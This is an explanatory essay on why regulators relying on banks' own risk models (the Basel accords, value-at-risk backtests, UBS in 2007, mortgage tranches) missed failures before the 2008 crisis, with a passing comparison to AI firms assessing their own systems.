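# Why failures of complex models go undetected before a crisis when regulators rely on firms' own risk management

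## How a bank's own risk estimate became its legal requirement

Banks lend money that they borrow from depositors and investors. Public authorities regulate banks to keep losses on that lending from falling on depositors or taxpayers, mainly by requiring a minimum amount of capital, the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before its creditors lose anything. Setting that minimum requires an estimate of how much the bank could lose. From the late 1990s, regulators in the largest economies let banks make many of these estimates themselves, using risk models that the banks had built. A risk model uses data and assumptions to estimate how much a firm could lose and how often. Bank regulators call it an internal model when the firm builds and runs it and the regulator accepts its output for legal purposes.

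The 2008 financial crisis exposed the weakness of relying on banks' own risk estimates. Large banks lost sums that their models had treated as nearly impossible, and examiners, the regulators' inspecting staff, had seldom forced a correction beforehand. Regulators of other new and complex products also rely on the producer's own risk management. Companies that train the most capable AI systems, for instance, largely assess the dangers of those systems themselves. Banking has the longest record of how such oversight works.

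### Capital, leverage and risk weights

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes, not a reserve of cash in a vault. Suppose a bank owns assets worth 1,000 million euros, funded by 950 million from depositors and other lenders and 50 million from shareholders. The shareholders' 50 million is the bank's capital. If the bank writes off 30 million of loans, its capital drops to 20 million and every depositor is still safe. If it writes off 60 million, it owes more than it owns.

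The simplest test of a bank's safety is the leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures, with no adjustment for estimated risk. Here it is 50 divided by 1,000, or 5%. The obvious objection is that this ratio treats a government bond the same as a loan to a struggling manufacturer. Risk weights account for the difference. The bank multiplies each asset by a factor that represents its riskiness, and must hold capital of at least 8% of the weighted total.

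| Asset | Amount (millions) | Risk weight under the 1988 accord | Risk-weighted amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 200 | 0% | 0 |
| Residential mortgages | 400 | 50% | 200 |
| Loans to companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 |

Eight per cent of 600 million is 48 million, so the bank passes with 2 million to spare.

These weights came from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central bankers and bank regulators that the central-bank governors of the Group of Ten countries set up in 1975. It usually meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel. Its accords have no legal force until national authorities write them into their own rules. Most large economies did so with the 1988 accord, later known as Basel I.

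Regulators have to impose a minimum because a bank and the public want different amounts of capital. The Basel Committee's *An Explanatory Note on the Basel II IRB Risk Weight Functions* (2005) explains that holding less capital frees a bank's resources for profitable investment but raises the chance that a bad year leaves it insolvent. Other people bear part of the cost of insolvency, which Weber (2010), in *New Governance, Financial Regulation, and Challenges to Legitimacy*, says includes public bailouts and damage to the wider economy. He gives capital rules two purposes, to secure a buffer against losses and to tax riskier lines of business by making them carry more capital. Both purposes require someone to know which lines are riskier.

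The 1988 weights reflected very little of that knowledge. Every loan to a company carried a weight of 100%, whether the borrower was a blue-chip exporter or close to default, so both loans needed 8 million of capital per 100 million lent. The weaker borrower paid more interest, which made the weaker loan the better use of scarce capital. A bank could also sell its safest company loans and keep the rest. Its required capital then fell in proportion to the loans sold, although most of the risk stayed. Banks also exploited the boundaries between categories. A commitment to lend for up to a year needed no capital, so banks wrote commitments that ran for 364 days. Under such a crude rule, banks shift towards the risks it measures badly, and their reported capital ratios gradually become a poorer guide to their condition.

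### Value at risk and the amendment of 1996

Basel I dealt with credit risk, the risk that a borrower fails to pay. By the early 1990s the large banks also ran big trading businesses in bonds, shares, currencies and derivatives, which could lose money when market prices moved. In April 1993 the Basel Committee proposed a standard calculation for this market risk. The banks already had their own calculations and asked to use them. According to the Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), the revised proposal of April 1995 responded to that request, and the final version followed in January 1996.

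The banks' calculations went back about two decades. McNamara, Braun-Munzinger and Metrick (2014), in *Basel III C*, trace them to Charles Sanford and Dan Borge at Bankers Trust, an American bank. In the late 1970s the two men began to compare the return on each transaction with the capital the bank would need to cover its largest likely loss. In 1994 J.P. Morgan released RiskMetrics, a method that came with data and software, and much of the industry built on it.

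These methods produce a value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If the ten-day VaR at 99% is 30 million, the bank expects to lose more than 30 million in one ten-day period out of a hundred, but the VaR does not show how much more. One common way to compute a one-day VaR is to take the price changes of the last 250 trading days, apply each day's changes to the positions the bank holds today, and rank the 250 resulting gains and losses. The 99% VaR then lies between the second and third worst results. RiskMetrics instead calculates VaR from the estimated volatility of each source of risk and the correlations between them.

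Whoever estimates the correlation between two risks can decide whether the second one requires extra capital. McNamara and colleagues use J.P. Morgan's own example of an American company that holds a government bond in a foreign currency. The bond loses value if foreign interest rates rise or if the currency falls. Suppose each risk alone has a VaR of 10 million. If the two always strike together, the bond's VaR is 20 million. If they are unrelated, the standard formula for combining them gives about 14 million. With a correlation of minus 0.5, it gives 10 million, the same as for one risk alone.

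The rule of 1996 turned the bank's VaR into a legal requirement in a few steps. The bank computes VaR every day at the 99% level, for a price shock equal to ten trading days, from at least one year of past data. The capital it must hold against market risk is then

requirement = the larger of (a) yesterday's VaR and (b) (3 + k) × the average VaR of the last 60 business days.

The term k is a penalty that starts at zero and rises if backtests, which compare the bank's past forecasts with actual results, turn out badly. A bank with a steady one-day VaR of 10 million has a ten-day VaR of 31.6 million under the usual scaling by the square root of ten. It must hold three times that amount in capital, or about 95 million. Yesterday's VaR sets the capital requirement only when it has suddenly jumped to about three times the recent average.

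Banks disliked the multiplier, and some told the Basel Committee that their models were precise enough not to need one. The Committee kept it, and the reasons it published anticipated later failures. Extreme price moves happen more often than the normal distribution implies, and the past is an imperfect guide because volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. Models cannot adequately capture exceptional events, and many use simplified methods to value options and other complex instruments. The Committee also knew that a short data window covering a calm period could produce a very low measure of risk, but it settled on a minimum of one year as a compromise with the need to respond quickly to new conditions.

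The rule's drafters did not naively trust banks' models, and they included a safeguard that multiplies a bank's own risk estimate by three. But this keeps the requirement proportional to the estimate. If the estimate is a tenth of the true risk, the requirement is still far too low.

The 1995 proposal would have made banks simply add up their VaR figures for interest rates, currencies, shares and commodities. After the consultation, the Committee let them use their own estimates of correlation across these categories as well, provided that the regulator found the measuring system sound. It was stricter about specific risk, the danger that a security loses value for reasons specific to its issuer. Banks had offered little evidence that their models captured this danger for debt securities. They could still model it, but the resulting charge had to be at least half the standard one.

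National rules followed quickly. In September 1996, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks in the United States, issued a joint rule with the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (OCC, 1996). The rule removed debt and equity positions in a bank's trading account from the credit-risk calculation, so the capital a bank had to hold against a bond now depended partly on which account it kept the bond in.

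### From trading positions to loans

Extending delegation to ordinary lending was a large step because banks had less data on credit risk than on market risk. Models of market risk can use daily prices, but loans rarely change hands and seldom default, and a decade of loan records might include only one recession. J.P. Morgan admitted this difference in the technical document for CreditMetrics, the credit risk model it published in 1997. McNamara and colleagues quote the statement that the model "seeks to construct what it cannot directly observe", which is how much a loan's value varies as the borrower's credit quality changes.

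Basel II, which let banks use their own risk estimates to calculate their capital requirements, was published in June 2004 as the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards*. It kept the 8% minimum and described the greater use of banks' internal assessments as a significant innovation. Banks without approved models would use fixed risk weights, linked in many cases to the grades of credit rating agencies. Banks with approval could choose the internal ratings-based approach. Under its foundation version, the bank estimates how likely each borrower is to default and takes the other risk figures from the regulator. Under the advanced version, the bank estimates nearly all the figures itself. Retail lending, which includes residential mortgages, has no foundation version, so a bank that uses internal ratings for it supplies all the loss estimates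 itself.

Basel II came too late to explain all of the 2008 crisis. The Basel Committee planned to introduce the foundation version at the end of 2006 and the advanced version at the end of 2007, when the crisis had already begun. While the risks were building up, most banks still followed the 1988 risk weights for loans and the 1996 rule for trading positions. Meanwhile, the US Securities and Exchange Commission had extended the internal-models approach to the large investment banks. Basel II is still the fullest statement of the idea and shows most precisely how a bank's estimate becomes a requirement.

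### The formula and its inputs

The internal ratings-based approach separates expected from unexpected loss. A bank with thousands of borrowers expects some to default every year, and it covers this expected loss through the interest it charges and the provisions it sets aside. Capital covers unexpected loss, the amount by which losses in a very bad year exceed the average. The Committee set the confidence level at 99.9%, so that losses should exceed the bank's capital on average once in a thousand years.

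For a loan to a company, the capital requirement K, as a share of the amount lent, is

K = [LGD × N( (G(PD) + √R × G(0.999)) / √(1 − R) ) − PD × LGD] × (1 + (M − 2.5) × b) / (1 − 1.5 × b)

PD is the probability that the borrower defaults within a year. LGD, loss given default, is the share of the loan the bank then fails to recover. M is the remaining maturity in years, and b is a number the accord derives from PD. N is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a threshold into a probability, and G is its inverse.

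The large fraction inside N expresses the formula's main idea, which Oldrich Vasicek developed from earlier work by Robert Merton. Each borrower's financial health is modelled as the sum of two random influences, the state of the economy and the borrower's own luck. R, the asset correlation, sets the weight given to the economy. A borrower defaults when the sum falls below a threshold, and G(PD) sets the threshold so that this happens with probability PD in an average year. G(0.999) sets the economy to its worst level in a thousand years, and N then gives the default rate for that year. Multiplying this rate by LGD gives the year's loss, and subtracting PD × LGD removes the expected loss that provisions already cover. The last factor raises the charge for longer loans, whose borrowers have more time to deteriorate. The risk weight is K × 12.5 because 12.5 is one divided by 8%, so 8% of the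 weighted amount gives exactly K.

| Input | Who supplies it (loans to companies) | Limits and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of default (PD) | The bank, in both versions | Long-run average of one-year default rates; never below 0.03%; at least five years of data, with relief in the first years |
| Loss given default (LGD) | Foundation: the regulator, 45% for ordinary unsecured loans and 75% for subordinated ones. Advanced: the bank | The bank's own figure must reflect an economic downturn |
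| Exposure at default (EAD), the amount owed when the borrower defaults | Foundation: regulatory values. Advanced: the bank | The bank's own figure must be a long-run average weighted by defaults |
| Maturity (M) | Foundation: normally fixed at 2.5 years. Advanced: the bank calculates it | A prescribed method of calculation |
| Correlation (R) | The Basel Committee, by a formula that runs from 24% for the safest borrowers to 12% for the weakest | The bank cannot change it |
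| Confidence level | The Basel Committee, 99.9% | The bank cannot change it |

The structure of the formula is therefore public and the same for every bank, but the most influential figures come from the bank itself. The structure also has a weakness, which comes from the Basel Committee's aim of making the capital for a loan depend on that loan alone, whatever else the bank owned. The Committee wanted this because a full portfolio calculation would have been too complex for most banks and regulators. Only a model with a single economy-wide factor has this property, and it assumes that the bank has a great many small, well-spread loans. In its explanatory note, the Committee left it to regulators to judge banks that depart from this ideal, for example by lending heavily to one industry.

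Regulators mostly check the process behind the estimates. Under the Basel Committee's minimum requirements, a unit independent of the lending staff must run the rating system, the board and senior management must approve its main features, and internal audit must review it every year. The bank must have used a broadly similar system for three years before it qualifies. The ratings must also play an essential part in its actual lending decisions (the "use test"), so the bank cannot keep a second set of numbers for the regulator. Where data are poor, the bank must add a margin of conservatism. The burden is on the bank to satisfy the regulator that the model predicts well, including on data that its builders had not used. The Committee said it did not intend to dictate the form or details of a bank's risk management.

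Some of the requirements were mild. Each bank had to run a credit stress test, which calculated its position in a bad scenario, but the bank chose the scenario itself, subject to review. The Committee said the test was not meant to make banks consider the worst case, and gave two consecutive quarters of zero growth as an example scenario. The Committee was more cautious about mortgages. For a three-year transition period, its 2004 rules barred banks from assuming a loss given default below 10% on these loans, because it recognized that house prices can move in very long cycles that a short run of data fails to show.

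### What one estimate is worth

Suppose a bank lends 100 million euros to a large company for 2.5 years without security, so loss given default is 45%. The bank's rating system puts the borrower in a grade with a default probability of 1%. A somewhat better grade would have a default probability of 0.5%. The formula gives the following results for the two grades.

| Step | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
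|---|---|---|
| Correlation R | 19.3% | 21.3% |
| Default rate in the terrible year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss in that year (× 45%) | 6.31% | 4.40% |
| Less expected loss | 0.45% | 0.23% |
| Factor for maturity | 1.26 | 1.33 |
| Capital requirement K | 7.39% | 5.57% |
| Risk weight (K × 12.5) | 92.3% | 69.6% |
| Capital on 100 million | 7.4 million | 5.6 million |

The risk weights match the 92.32% and 69.61% in Basel II's illustrative table. Under the 1988 accord, both loans would have needed 8 million of capital.

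Halving the estimated probability of default cuts the required capital by only about a quarter, because the formula treats safer borrowers as more exposed to the general economy and their loans as having more room to deteriorate over time. Loss given default multiplies the whole expression, so a bank on the advanced version that halves this estimate halves the capital required for the loan. Halving both estimates would reduce the requirement to 2.8 million.

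The bank at the start would need much less capital after this change. Suppose its company loans have the weight of 69.6%, and its mortgages have a default probability of 0.5% and a loss given default of 25%, for which the Basel II table lists a weight of 19.5%. With government bonds still at zero, the weighted total falls from 600 million to about 356 million, and the minimum capital from 48 million to 28.5 million. If the bank held only this minimum, its leverage ratio would be below 3%, with the same assets as before. The Committee foresaw such falls and limited them for a time. According to the text on the BIS website, banks on the foundation version faced a floor that began at 95% and fell to 90% and then 80% in successive years. Basel II also allowed national authorities to add a leverage ratio, but did not require one.

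Whether 28.5 million is too little depends on whether the bank's estimates are right. If these mortgages and loans are as safe as the bank estimates, the old requirement was wasteful and the new one is an improvement.

### The general form and the case for it

Other industries have similar arrangements, and legal scholars had described the pattern before Basel II. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed enforced self-regulation, in which each firm writes rules for its own circumstances, the regulator approves them or sends them back, and a breach of the approved rules is a breach of the law. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer sorted regulation by the stage at which it intervenes. A regulator can prescribe a technology, such as a chimney filter, limit results, such as the tonnes of pollutant that leave the chimney, or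 require the firm to analyse its own hazards and plan against them, as food-safety rules do for processing plants. Coglianese and Lazer saw most promise in the last approach where firms differ too much for one prescribed technology and where the regulator cannot easily measure results.

Banking appears to meet both conditions. Two banks of equal size may hold quite different assets, and no instrument measures the chance that a bank will fail next year. The internal-models rules combine the two ideas. The regulator approves how the bank manages its estimates, and the estimates then have legal effect. Weber classes these rules as a form of what scholars call new governance, in which public and private bodies share the work of regulating. He describes them as a way to close the information gap between the regulator and a firm whose business has become too complex and changes too fast for outsiders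 to follow.

The case for this arrangement is strong. Banks have the loan files, repayment histories and specialists, and public agencies find it hard to hire people with the same modelling skills. An agency that tried to write a separate rule for every new derivative would always be behind the market. Experience with Basel I suggests that fixed weights are also dangerous, because they reward banks for finding assets that are riskier than their category. A requirement that follows estimated risk weakens that reward and gives banks a reason to build better systems. McNamara and colleagues explain that internal models typically produced lower capital charges than the standard approach, which observers widely saw as a deliberate incentive. Regulators also worried that a requirement detached from banks' own methods would displace those methods and leave managers with a compliance exercise instead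 of a working knowledge of their risks. The Basel Committee (1996) therefore presented the conditions for using internal models as a way to reinforce banks' own risk management.

The Basel Committee chose the 99.9% level partly to allow for the errors that banks would inevitably make in their estimates. Suppose 1% of the borrowers in a large, well-diversified portfolio default each year, but the bank reports a rate of 0.5%. Leaving aside the maturity factor, the formula would still require enough provisions and capital to cover losses in all but about one year in 250, instead of the intended one in 1,000. This is a real loss of safety, but hardly a reckless one. The system could tolerate errors of this size if some banks overestimated their risk while others underestimated it.

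Critics of the arrangement doubt that errors are so convenient. McNamara and colleagues cite Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, who in 2012 called internal models "a subsidy to complexity" that made risk harder to monitor. Weber accepts the reasons for delegation but concludes that it failed here, because a regulator that depends on the firm to assess the risk is exposed to capture and can come to share the firm's view without anyone intending it. Independent checks on the numbers protect against capture, but banking has fewer of them than most industries. A food inspector can take a sample and have a laboratory result within days, without relying on the plant's hazard plan. A bank examiner checking whether a borrower's default probability is 1% or 0.5% has to wait for defaults, and in a grade of 200 such borrowers the difference is, on average, one default a year.

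## Why past results cannot confirm a model of rare losses

Market risk models look easier to check than models of lending risk, because an examiner need not wait years for defaults. A bank calculates its VaR every evening and knows by the next evening what it gained or lost. The 1996 rule on market risk made the backtest, which compares the VaR forecast with the actual result, the regulator's main check on a bank's model. Each day the loss exceeds the forecast counts as an exception.

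### The Basel backtest

Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank counts its exceptions each quarter over the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate 99% VaR should produce 2.5 exceptions on average. Zero to four exceptions put the bank in the green zone, which has no consequences. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the multiplier on its average VaR normally rises from 3 to between 3.40 and 3.85, unless the bank can demonstrate that its model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier rises to 4 and the regulator presumes that the model is faulty. The zones are still in use. The Saudi central bank repeats them in its *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, and the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, in force since 2022, also covers backtests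 of single trading desks.

How much a count proves depends on how often accurate and inaccurate models would each produce it. If exceptions occur independently of each other, the chance of exactly x exceptions in 250 days is

P(x) = [250! / (x! × (250 − x)!)] × p^x × (1 − p)^(250 − x)

where p is the true chance of an exception on any one day. The table shows what this means for models of different quality. True coverage is the share of days on which the loss really does stay within the VaR.

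| True coverage | Average exceptions a year | Green zone | Yellow zone | Red zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone by chance in about 11% of years. A model with 98% coverage, which produces twice the proper number of exceptions, stays in the zone about 44% of the time, and one with three times the proper number stays in it about 13% of the time. Moving the boundary reduces one error but increases the other. If the yellow zone began at four exceptions, 24% of accurate models would fall into it, and 26% of models with 98% coverage would still be in the green zone. The Basel Committee chose three zones because it acknowledged that no single threshold keeps both errors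 low. Yet it described the chance of accepting an inaccurate model in the green zone as small, which its own figure for 98% coverage contradicts.

Statisticians call a test's chance of catching a model that really is wrong its power. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a formal version of the count. For x exceptions in T days, with an observed rate q = x/T and a promised rate p, his statistic is

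POF = 2 × ln[ ((1 − q) / (1 − p))^(T − x) × (q / p)^x ]

Kupiec's likelihood-ratio statistic compares the observed rate of exceptions, which are days when losses exceed the model's estimate, with the predicted rate. It is zero when the two rates are equal and grows as they diverge. Over 250 days at a predicted rate of 1%, the statistic is 3.56 for six exceptions and 5.50 for seven. The usual cut-off is 3.84, which an accurate model should exceed about one time in twenty, so a model with seven exceptions fails.

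*A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures* (Campbell, 2005) reports Kupiec's finding that, with one year of data, his test has only about a 65% chance of detecting a bank whose losses exceed its reported VaR on 3% of days instead of 1%. (Campbell gives the cut-off as eight exceptions, but the figure fits seven. At eight, the chance is about 50%.) Two years of data raise the chance to roughly 90%, but a bad model can then stay in use longer before anyone rejects it. *Testing the test* (2016), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, shows that the shape of a portfolio's distribution of gains and losses significantly affects how often Kupiec's test passes a wrong model.

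These misses are not alarming in themselves, because a multiplier of three easily covers them. If gains and losses follow the normal distribution, a bank that reports the 3% figure understates its VaR by about 20%. With the heavier tails common in markets, Campbell puts the understatement at 27%.

The greater danger comes from rare, large losses, which barely affect the count of exceptions. Suppose a trading desk sells insurance against an event that has a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening on any day, or about once in ten years. The desk earns a small premium every day and loses 500 million euros when the event occurs. Its 99% VaR is correctly zero, because it loses money on far fewer than 1% of days. In nine years out of ten the backtest shows no exceptions. When the event does occur, the backtest shows one exception, which leaves the bank in the green zone even if the loss has made it insolvent.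 The Basel Committee advised regulators to worry more about exceptions far larger than the VaR, but the zones depend only on the number of exceptions.

The backtest also uses a one-day VaR, while capital depends on a ten-day VaR, because a trading bank's positions change too much over ten days to compare the ten-day VaR fairly with actual results. In any case, a year contains only 25 separate ten-day periods, so an accurate model would produce one ten-day exception every four years on average.

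### What a spotless record proves

Even a record with no failures leaves room for a surprisingly high failure rate. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. At any higher failure rate, a clean record would be a stroke of luck rarer than one in twenty. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

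n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper bound is about 3/n. This rule of three holds for any series of independent trials, including tests of an AI system.

For a bank with no exceptions in 250 days, the upper bound on the exception rate is 3/250, or 1.2%, so even a year without exceptions cannot confirm the 1% rate that a 99% VaR implies. Confirming it would take about 300 days without an exception, which is feasible. Basel II's standard for loans is that losses should exceed capital once in a thousand years, and confirming that in the same way would take about 3,000 years without a failure. The approximation is rough for a ten-year record, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%. Ten years of survival is therefore not enough on its own to rule out a failure rate of one in every four years.

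Pooling the records of 100 banks over 30 years provides 3,000 bank-years, but these are not the independent trials the rule needs, because banks in one economy go through the same recessions. In Basel II's own formula, a single economy-wide factor drives defaults at all of them. If 100 banks come through a calm decade, their records are therefore little better evidence about a terrible year than one bank's would be.

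Crisis years are also scarce in the data. *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2023) cites a database of crises in which the typical member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is in a systemic financial crisis one year in 43. Basel II set a minimum of five years of data for estimating default probabilities. At that rate of crises, almost 90% of five-year runs contain no crisis year. The share is higher if crisis years cluster, as they usually do.

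### When conditions change

The arithmetic so far has assumed that future days resemble past ones. If they don't, a model can go from too cautious to far too optimistic within weeks. Suppose a bank sets its VaR correctly for a calm market with normally distributed results, at 2.33 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results vary). If volatility then triples, the same VaR is only 0.78 of the new standard deviation, and losses exceed it on about 22% of days instead of 1%. A model that ranks the last five years of results, about 1,250 days, adjusts slowly. It places its 99% VaR near the thirteenth worst result, so about a dozen very bad days have to enter the sample before the VaR reflects the new conditions alone.

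UBS, the Swiss bank, used a five-year window. According to its 2008 annual report, it had no exceptions at the 99% level from 1998 to 2006, 29 in 2007 and 50 in 2008. The 2008 figure is one trading day in five, close to the rate in the example. UBS explained in the report that a model with such a long window responds slowly when volatility rises.

The nine years without an exception were also a sign that UBS's model was inaccurate. An accurate model would have produced about 22 exceptions in that time, and the chance of it producing none is below one in a billion. UBS's VaR was plainly too high for the results it was reporting. But the Basel zones penalise only an excess of exceptions, so a count of zero looked like the best possible result. Nor did that count show that the same model would understate losses once the market turned.

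When the exceptions came, they came too fast for the penalty to matter. UBS had 16 in the third quarter of 2007 alone, according to the trade publication Risk in *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, which was enough for the red zone. The bank lost about 19 billion dollars on mortgage-backed securities that year. The multiplier rises by a third only after the exceptions are counted, so it cannot supply capital for losses that have already happened. The bank's regulator, the Swiss Federal Banking Commission (SFBC, 2008), found that major risks went unrecognised until the crisis unfolded. UBS's internal inquiry called the investment bank's dependence on VaR "inappropriate", as Risk reported in *UBS report lists failures in risk management*.

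Other banks also had more exceptions in that quarter. But the figures are hard to compare because some banks publish VaR at 95%, which losses should exceed on one day in twenty. The last column below shows how many exceptions an accurate model would have on average in 63 trading days.

| Bank | VaR level | Exceptions, third quarter of 2007 | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | 99% | 16 | 0.6 |
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 7 | 0.6 |
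| Bear Stearns | 95% | 10 | 3.2 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 5 | 3.2 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 3 | 3.2 |

Lehman Brothers, which went bankrupt a year later, had almost exactly the number of exceptions that an accurate model would produce. UBS had by far the most and survived, with help from the Swiss state. Five banks are a small sample, but *Exceptions to the rule*, another article in Risk, looked at the crisis as a whole and also concluded that exceptions could not be used to predict which banks would fail or come under strain. Models adjusted the following year. Alexander Campbell's *The risk of value-at-risk* surveyed the figures that major banks published for 2008 and found that VaR had risen sharply. Exceptions had soared as well, so the models were still behind the market.

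*An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) provides the best evidence on timing. It compares each bank's VaR with its daily trading results, using data that five large American banks gave to the Federal Reserve. The data start in the early 2000s for most of the banks and end after the main events of the crisis. Before June 2007, most of the banks had almost no exceptions, and their average VaR was roughly twice the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. After that date, three banks had exceptions on 2.7% to 4% of days, and the other two on 5% and 10%.

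Over the whole period, however, the exception rates of four of the five banks were statistically indistinguishable from 1%, because the quiet years offset the bad ones. A regulator who followed the usual advice to test a longer sample would therefore have passed those four models. A test for clustering rejected all five. Such a test can check whether an exception is more likely on the day after another one, which should not happen if the VaR adjusts to changing conditions. The Basel count ignores the order of exceptions, so four on consecutive days leave a bank in the green zone, although Campbell points out that such a streak may be more dangerous than a larger number spread over time.

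O'Brien and Szerszen also explain why the models erred in both directions. The banks' reported results included fees and interest, which are usually positive and which VaR leaves out, so exceptions were rarer than they should have been. The models used between one and five years of market data, often updated with a delay, so VaR moved over months while actual results swung from week to week. GARCH, a standard statistical method that re-estimates volatility every day from a bank's own results, did better in both periods. During the crisis it still produced too many exceptions, but there were fewer than with the banks' models and they did not cluster. Better modelling could therefore have prevented part of the failure. But GARCH has a serious drawback for managers: a forecast made from the bank's total results cannot show which positions carry the risk.

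This was already known by 2007. In a study published in 2002, O'Brien and Jeremy Berkowitz found that VaR at six large American banks was generally too high between 1998 and 2000, but that exceptions clustered in the turmoil after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998.

### Bad luck or a bad model

A bank that suffers an extreme loss can always blame chance. In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, explained heavy losses at the bank's hedge funds by telling the *Financial Times* that it had seen moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Kevin Dowd, John Cotter, Chris Humphrey and Margaret Woods calculated in *How Unlucky Is 25-Sigma?* (2008) that, under the normal distribution, a single daily loss of that size should occur about once in 10^135 years, whereas the universe is little more than 10^10 years old.

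The forecasts were clearly wrong. If the true standard deviation was ten times the estimate, the same moves were 2.5 standard deviations, which is bad but not extraordinary. After the first day, even someone who had put the chance of such a large error at one in a million should have thought it more likely than that the model was right. The calculation does not identify the cause of the error. The forecasters may have used data from a calm period, assumed the wrong distribution or not realized how many other funds held the same positions.

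Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has long argued that the problem is more basic than a shortage of data. With Hyun Song Shin he separated exogenous risk, which analysts estimate from past prices as if market participants had no effect on them, from endogenous risk, which arises from how participants react to one another. In a crisis, banks and funds stop trusting the firms they trade with and sell to save themselves, which pushes prices down further. This behaviour appears only under extreme stress, so data from calm periods contain almost no trace of it. Danielsson and Uthemann add that every crisis differs in its details, and that regulators find out which data they needed only once it is under way. Monitoring everything in advance would produce more false alarms than they could handle.

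Danielsson's case is strongest for crises that affect the whole system. He and Uthemann accept that treating risk as exogenous is usually harmless in day-to-day regulation, where events are frequent and data plentiful. There is also limited support for a feedback loop that he and others have proposed, in which rising VaR figures force many banks to sell at once, driving prices down further. O'Brien and Szerszen found that banks' VaR figures did rise together during the crisis, but over months, and they doubted that such a slow adjustment could have the strong effects the theory predicts.

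*Model Risk of Risk Models* (2016), a later paper by Danielsson, Kevin James, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer, measures how much common risk models disagree about the same assets. The models' forecasts are similar in calm periods, so the choice of model hardly matters then, but they diverge widely during market distress. Regulators therefore have the least reason to trust any one model when they most urgently need a forecast.

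Banks' own models also give different results for the same portfolio. McNamara and colleagues describe an exercise in which the Basel Committee gave 15 international banks the same hypothetical trading portfolios. For the most diversified portfolio, which consisted mostly of simple products, the banks' capital figures ranged from 13.4 million to 34.2 million euros. A second round with 17 banks and more complex products found similar differences, and one of the main causes was how long a data period each bank used. Backtesting cannot easily settle this choice, because the period that looks best in a calm year may be the worst one when conditions change.

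### The defence of VaR

Defenders of VaR reply that a 99% one-day VaR is meant to describe the kind of bad day that comes two or three times a year, so critics are wrong to fault it for missing crises. The Basel Committee thought that shifts in market behaviour could upset any VaR model. In 1996 it accepted that a major shift could push even an accurate model into the red zone, in which case the regulator might ask for a quick update of the model instead of treating ten exceptions as ten separate faults. The Committee knew that backtests had little power but still preferred them to pure judgement, or to a rule that gave banks no incentive to improve their models.

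Even if the level of a VaR figure is wrong, a trading manager can learn something from it about whether today's positions are riskier than last month's. O'Brien and Szerszen found that before the crisis, higher VaR figures at most of the banks tended to precede larger swings in the next day's results. This remained true during the crisis at the three better-performing banks.

Capital rules, however, depend on the level of VaR being right. They set the buffer for extraordinary losses by multiplying VaR, which measures losses on ordinary bad days, by three, and no backtest checks whether three is enough. At the two weakest banks in the Federal Reserve data, the average VaR during the crisis was at most 30% of the loss they exceeded on 1% of days. Tripling it would still have left it below an accurate VaR, with nothing to cover larger losses.

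## Why models of mortgage securities were wrong together

UBS was one of many banks and investors around the world that held American mortgage securities with top credit ratings. Most of them made related mistakes because they relied on a few similar models, fitted to the same few years of data, and on three rating agencies that used such models to grade the securities. A regulator who compared one bank's estimates with another's could easily have taken their agreement as evidence that the estimates were right.

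### How pooling makes safe securities from risky loans

A mortgage lender sells its loans to an investment bank, which transfers several thousand of them to a company that exists only to own them. That company pays for the loans by selling securities, and it passes the borrowers' payments on to the investors who buy them. The securities differ in risk because they are divided into tranches, which absorb losses on the loans in a fixed order. The junior tranche loses money first. The mezzanine tranche loses money only once the junior tranche is worth nothing, and the senior tranche only once both are.

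Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, explain the effect with a pool of two bonds. Each bond pays one dollar, or nothing if it defaults, which happens with a probability of 10%. The junior tranche loses its dollar if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time (10% × 10%). If the bonds always default together, it fails 10% of the time and is no safer than the bonds themselves. Between these extremes, the probability that both default is

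P(both) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

where p is the default probability of each bond and ρ is the correlation between their defaults.

| Correlation between defaults | Senior tranche fails | Junior tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 17.2% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

The two probabilities in each row add up to 20% because correlation shifts losses between the two groups of investors without changing how many bonds default on average. An analyst can therefore estimate the average loss on a pool correctly and still badly misjudge the risk of its safest tranche.

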